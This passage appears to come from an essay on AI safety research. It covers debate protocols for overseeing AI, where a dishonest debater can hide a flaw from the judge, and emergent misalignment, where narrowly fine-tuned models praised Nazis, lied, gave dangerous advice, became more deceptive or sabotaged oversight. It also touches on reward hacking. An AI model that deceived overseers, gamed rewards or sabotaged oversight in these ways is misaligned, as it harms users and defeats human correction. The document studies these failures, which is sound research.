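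Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy, as does *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and two agents took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

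The theorem assumed that the honest debater could carry out every step needed to be sure of winning, but this might take an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, so they lose the advantage of focusing on one small disagreement.

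Debates that do zoom in have another weakness, which had appeared in experiments and which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows the honest debater that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But the honest debater can't tell which one without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

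In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the mistake:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each claim.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim, and human judgement settles the last one.
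5. At each stage the prover earns more the further off the probability was, but only for getting the direction right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose one of ten claims is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same thing in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake.

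The main theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. An argument is "ρ-stable" if changing each claim's probability by at most ε can overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

- An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer all the smaller questions, can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).
- Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average reward to at most (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small error. The estimator needs more computing power to make η smaller, but the amount is limited relative to the prover's.

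So a prover who often gives wrong answers should expect to earn less than an honest one, but the difference can be very small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/256, and η has to be well below that for the comparison to be informative.

Stability also limits which arguments can win. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support a conclusion, that conclusion is fairly stable, because many of the studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument with many steps that fails if any one of them is wrong is much less stable. An estimator can defeat such an argument even when the argument is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one.

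In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that a faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Most debate experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges have done worse with a consultant than with debaters when the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. That makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who trusts the consultant will be right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more. A judge who answers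 alone is a tougher baseline.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results on debate, which are mixed. In the first experiments, short debates about long stories didn't help judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. When the debaters didn't have that advantage, judges with debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

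In their own experiments, the researchers had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recorded what the judges believed beforehand and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The judges then chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time.

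| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate raised people's accuracy from below chance to slightly above it. The consultancy group started ten points higher, which complicates the comparison between the two methods. Accuracy on related questions also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to these questions, but their statistical test gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance (*p* = 1.0). The two model judges in the table already scored about 85%, which left less room for improvement, and most other models had no comparable gain.

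*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that debate improved people's accuracy, by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Models instructed to imitate particular kinds of people judged debates with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people. A model judge may know more about the subject, so its final accuracy doesn't show how much the debate helped.

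### Whether the experiments test the theorems

| | In the proofs | In Carro and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Play optimally, or as well as a stated amount of computing allows | Models with an assigned side and no training in debate |
| Structure | Each round narrows the dispute to a smaller claim | Both sides argue about the whole question |
| Judge | Makes no mistakes about the final small claim | A person or model with prior beliefs reads the whole debate |
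| Result | Honest answers win when both sides play well | Accuracy before and after |

These experiments use the idea of debate but don't test the theorems about it. People learned from the debates, but the PSPACE result would be just as certain if they had learned nothing. The experiments come closer to testing the assumption that people can judge well when two capable systems disagree in front of them, though even here the match is loose, because in the proofs the judge decides only one small point.

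Experiments that train debaters come closer to the proposed technique. According to Carro and colleagues, one recent study found the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, compared with a standard method in which an AI system provides the feedback. This is a claim about technique, measured against a baseline, and it doesn't depend on any theorem. In another study, training with a weaker model as judge improved answers in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, whereas the proofs assume a judge without weaknesses.

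Some researchers are careful about how much they claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests only "a narrower prerequisite" for using debate to make a system safe: whether debate helps a weak judge recognise correct answers where someone can verify them. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what the full argument would need. A system must become good at debate, that skill must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and its users must be able to tolerate some mistakes. The theorems bear mainly on the link between winning debates and being honest.

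Researchers could test prover-estimator debate directly by training both sides under its rules on problems with known answers, including some, like the disguised prime, in which a dishonest prover can hide the mistake. According to the theorem, the prover's average reward should reach the honest level only if its answers are nearly always right. If a trained prover earned that much with wrong answers, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have failed in practice, and researchers could look for which one.

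## Experiments that show a model misbehaving

Unlike research on debate, where theory came before experiments, research on emergent misalignment began with an observation that experts had not predicted. Explanations and remedies followed. It is a good case for asking what researchers gain by demonstrating a model failure they can't yet explain or prevent.

### The first report

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. When asked about other subjects, these models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

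Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. The other, described earlier, had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. It didn't cause broad misbehaviour either, and Betley and colleagues suggested this was because the assistant's answers can be explained without assuming malice. Dubiński and colleagues' later result with GPT-4.1 weakens that suggestion.

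The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o. Among the open models, it was strongest in Qwen-Coder-32B, which gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and coherent ones only 69%. A model that is often incoherent may be damaged rather than malicious. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, therefore used three new datasets to build better examples to study. Their small models were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99%. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

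One reader objected that these models had generalised less far than Betley's. They had learned from bad advice on one topic and then gave bad answers to other open-ended requests for advice, whereas Betley's models had learned from code and then misbehaved in conversation. The rise from 6% to 40% may therefore partly reflect an easier generalisation.

Betley's rates measure how often the model misbehaves. The comparison with secure code also identifies something in the training data that causes the misbehaviour, which is a small gain in understanding, much like tracing GPT-4o's sycophancy to its training. The comparison doesn't explain why such narrow data has such a broad effect.

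### OpenAI's cause and correction

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an answer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Models fine-tuned on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on the correct ones didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

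To look for an internal cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components:

1. They measured each component's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 components whose activity rose most.
2. They added each of these to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether they improved.
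3. They selected the ten components with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated them.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers think that models learn many personas from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas that make such answers likely, which also brings out those personas' other behaviour.

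The interventions are good evidence that these components affect misalignment. But the team had selected the components for that effect, so successful steering isn't an independent test of the explanation. The data mixtures provide more useful evidence. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad examples was larger. Steering also worked better on some models than others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal information.

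Wang and colleagues corrected the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

This is a claim about technique, and it doesn't depend on the persona explanation. Someone who had never heard of personas might well have tried good examples after bad ones, so the correction's success is only weak evidence for the proposed cause.

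Later experiments suggest the correction may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they asked for answers in a code format, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times as many. That rate is still low, and much lower than when they mixed good and bad data from the start.

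In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and then alternated between training models on bad and good data. The models seemed to recover quickly, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. This doesn't show that length explains OpenAI's result, but a repeat of that experiment should use good and bad answers of the same length.

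### Competing and complementary explanations

OpenAI amended its account in a December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Tom Dupré la Tour examined the components whose activity had fallen after training on bad advice. Many of them responded to explanations and advice. Restoring the one whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. But suppressing such components in the original model often caused little misalignment. He concluded that toxic personas drive the behaviour while the ordinary assistant persona protects against it.

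*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in four open models. Steering individual components produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the persona account, though finding text that matches a component doesn't prove that the model learned the component from it.

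Even a correct account of the personas wouldn't explain why training selects them, since a model could have learned to write bad code and otherwise stayed harmless. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made this their main question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They also found a direction in the model's activity that controlled misalignment, but by comparing aligned and misaligned answers, without an autoencoder. The same direction controlled misalignment in models trained on different bad data.

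*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post about the same project, describes how the team forced a model to learn only the narrow task. Training on bad medical advice made a model misaligned on about 40% of general questions. Adding enough good advice on other subjects removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so this method failed to teach the narrow task.

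The team then penalised the model whenever its answers on other subjects moved away from those of the original. This produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They compared this narrow solution with the general one in three ways:

- The general solution fitted the training data better with a smaller change to the model.
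- When they added random noise to what the model had learned, the narrow solution got worse faster.
- When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

This explains why training favours the general solution, but not why that solution is so efficient. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to check internally whether a question is medical, and that training penalises it heavily whenever the check misses one. A reader doubted this, because models are very good at recognising medical questions. Soligo and colleagues say their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how other models will generalise.

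Another reader offered a more mundane explanation. GPT-4o had written the bad advice under instructions to give subtly harmful answers. The new model might be learning the equivalent of those short instructions, which could be easier than learning to misbehave on only one subject. Wang and colleagues have evidence against this being the whole explanation. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it has no other model's bad answers to copy.

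Most of these explanations could be true together. Training could change a persona inside the model, and efficiency could explain why. Dubiński and colleagues' results fit less well with a single bad persona that appears everywhere. Their models behaved well until a cue from the training data appeared, which suggests that models can also learn when to adopt a persona.

Predicting a model's behaviour is a better test of understanding than finding another component that steers it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. That would be useful even if nobody knew why it worked, but the activity may track the outcome without revealing the cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of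 the five highest-ranked attention heads recurred in every misaligned model it examined, but this does not establish that those heads do the same job in each model.

| Step | Best label | Why someone might dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code leads to broad misbehaviour (Betley and colleagues) | Measurement | The control with secure code identifies a cause |
| Small models misbehave more often and more coherently (Turner and colleagues) | Technique | It makes the failure easier to study but makes no model safer |
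| Personas drive the misbehaviour (Wang and colleagues) | Understanding | It doesn't explain why training selects them |
| A few good examples reverse it (Wang and colleagues) | Technique | Some misbehaviour may remain where the test doesn't look |
| The general solution is easier to learn (Soligo and colleagues) | Understanding | Nobody has shown that the measures predict new cases |
| Misbehaviour returns with the right cue (Dubiński and colleagues) | Measurement | It also supports a claim about how models learn |
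| Earlier activity predicts later answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Understanding | A prediction can succeed without an explanation |

### What a demonstration is worth

The best argument for counting a demonstration as understanding is that it can show a belief to be false. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. One well-controlled case, even an artificial one, was enough to disprove the assumption that narrow training has only narrow effects.

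The survey matters because almost any result can look surprising or obvious after the fact, and most demonstrations come without a record of what people expected. If everyone already thinks that a model will lie under enough pressure, the most they can learn from an experiment in which it lies is how often it does so.

A demonstration also gives theorists something to explain. Without Betley's experiment, OpenAI would have had no reason to look for personas that lead a model trained on bad code to give bad advice. The experiment therefore helped researchers gain understanding, though it was not itself an explanation. By Bird's standard, the experiment was progress as soon as people knew that the effect existed. Dellsén's standard requires a better grasp of how to explain or predict phenomena, and Betley's controls provided only a little of that.

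The usual objection is that the setting is contrived, since few developers would deliberately train an assistant on thousands of insecure programs. Wang and colleagues call their own setting artificial, and their more natural experiments had weaker results. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

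Emergent misalignment has also been found in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found it in a production reinforcement learning setting. So the objection is a good reason not to apply a rate from a laboratory experiment to a model in ordinary use, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the effect. Soligo and colleagues consider emergent misalignment "not that concerning" because it is so obvious, and worry more about other unexpected generalisations that nobody has noticed.

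The other objection is that a list of failures doesn't explain any of them. Giving the failures a shared name can make them seem explained. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that different fine-tuned models are misaligned in different ways, and introduces a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately. It compares each model with its original version and with one trained on matching harmless data. If the eight behaviours have different causes, explaining one of them will explain only part of what is called "emergent misalignment".

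### Evaluations

Demonstrations usually show that a failure is possible. Evaluations are tests of what models can do or tend to do, often used to compare models or decide whether to release one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) called evaluations "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input", but still listed them under "Understand existing models". It also described the search for strange behaviour as an input, because "you need data to theorise".

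In the 2025 edition, Arb Research gave evaluations their own section, with 12 subcategories. These contain 183 listings in total, though some papers may appear more than once. The largest groups are attacks on current models, with 57, and tests of capabilities, with 34.

The new section still mixes different kinds of claim. Its entry on deception covers research showing that models can learn to deceive, which may not involve a reusable test. Its entry on attacks includes causing bad behaviour to test theories, which could support a claim about understanding. Emergent misalignment began as a demonstration but appears in another part of the review. Readers therefore can't use the section's size to count measurement claims.

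Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, argue that building more tests won't be enough. They think a science needs theories about what it studies, testable hypotheses, and instruments that give consistent results and remain informative outside the laboratory. It also has to keep improving those instruments, whereas AI developers tend to release a benchmark and expect it to become much less useful within months.

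They use the thermometer as an example of how measurement can improve. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, which led people to look for a more reliable liquid, and further attempts at calibration led to a better understanding of temperature. Researchers could measure temperature without a finished theory of it, but they had to investigate why the readings conflicted.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a finding that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues, so a difference between their rates may come from the graders.

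Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, offer a way to find such problems. They borrow three steps from political science: define the concept precisely, choose a procedure for recognising it, and apply the procedure to particular cases. They want evaluators to do the same for the contexts and the metrics. Wang and colleagues' study would look roughly like this:

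| Step | What Wang and colleagues did | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | Counted malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts | Also counting a wish for more power, which they left out |
| Choose a procedure | Had GPT-4o grade answers with a rubric and a threshold | A different judge or threshold |
| Apply it | Used 44 questions and replaced incoherent answers | Questions that resemble the training data |

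The first step is partly conceptual, so better measurement may require an advance in understanding what "misaligned" means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, want people with different expertise to take part in debates about what such concepts mean. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tried using AI systems to help write the definitions, because writing them well takes so much effort.

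Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluators to compare test results with what happens in use. Reports collected after COVID-19 vaccination, for example, revealed a risk of heart inflammation and led to new advice for males aged 12 to 17. Similarly, if users misunderstand working programs written by an AI system, developers could add a test of whether people can read the code. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

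This kind of work costs money, and in 2022 a single run of one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want institutions that can pay for shared tools and long studies, as regulators do for cars and medicines.

Most of these proposals would make measurement claims more trustworthy but would not explain why models fail. Weidinger and colleagues recommend studying behaviour in real settings and treating the system as a black box where that helps. They also call for hypotheses, which would add more to understanding than the rest of their proposal. A team that predicts which users or settings will produce a failure, and why, learns more from the test than a team that only reports a rate.

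### Whether measurement needs its own category

One could count measurement as understanding, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do and as the 2024 review did with evaluations. This gives demonstrations credit for changing people's beliefs and avoids arguments about how much a controlled experiment explains. The drawback is that a field could appear to understand its systems better and better just by testing more of them. In the hypothetical literature of 28 claims used earlier, the share of understanding claims would rise from 43% to 68% with no new explanations.

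Counting measurement as technique makes more sense for new tests than for their results. A test that finds more hidden faults than an older one makes a safety task easier by a stated measure. But it would be odd to call Betley's finding a technique, because it didn't make anything easier or safer by a stated measure. In the same hypothetical literature, counting measurement as technique would raise the share of technique claims from 32% to 57%, so the two ways of reclassifying measurement lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of work dominates.

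A third category, "measurement", helps anyone who counts claims, because classifying these experiments as understanding or technique can hide a shortage of explanations or remedies. But it gives coders more boundaries to disagree about, and a funder may treat measurement as a lower grade of work and turn down an experiment that would have produced surprising results. A funder choosing between two proposals may not need the category if they can ask what each team expects to learn.

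Coders can apply the boundary more easily if they separate a rate from a claim about what causes it. The 6% rate in Betley's paper would be a measurement claim. The finding that training on insecure code causes misbehaviour, while training on secure code doesn't, would be an understanding claim supported by a control. The suggestion about malice would also be an understanding claim, and the coder should record that later evidence has weakened it.
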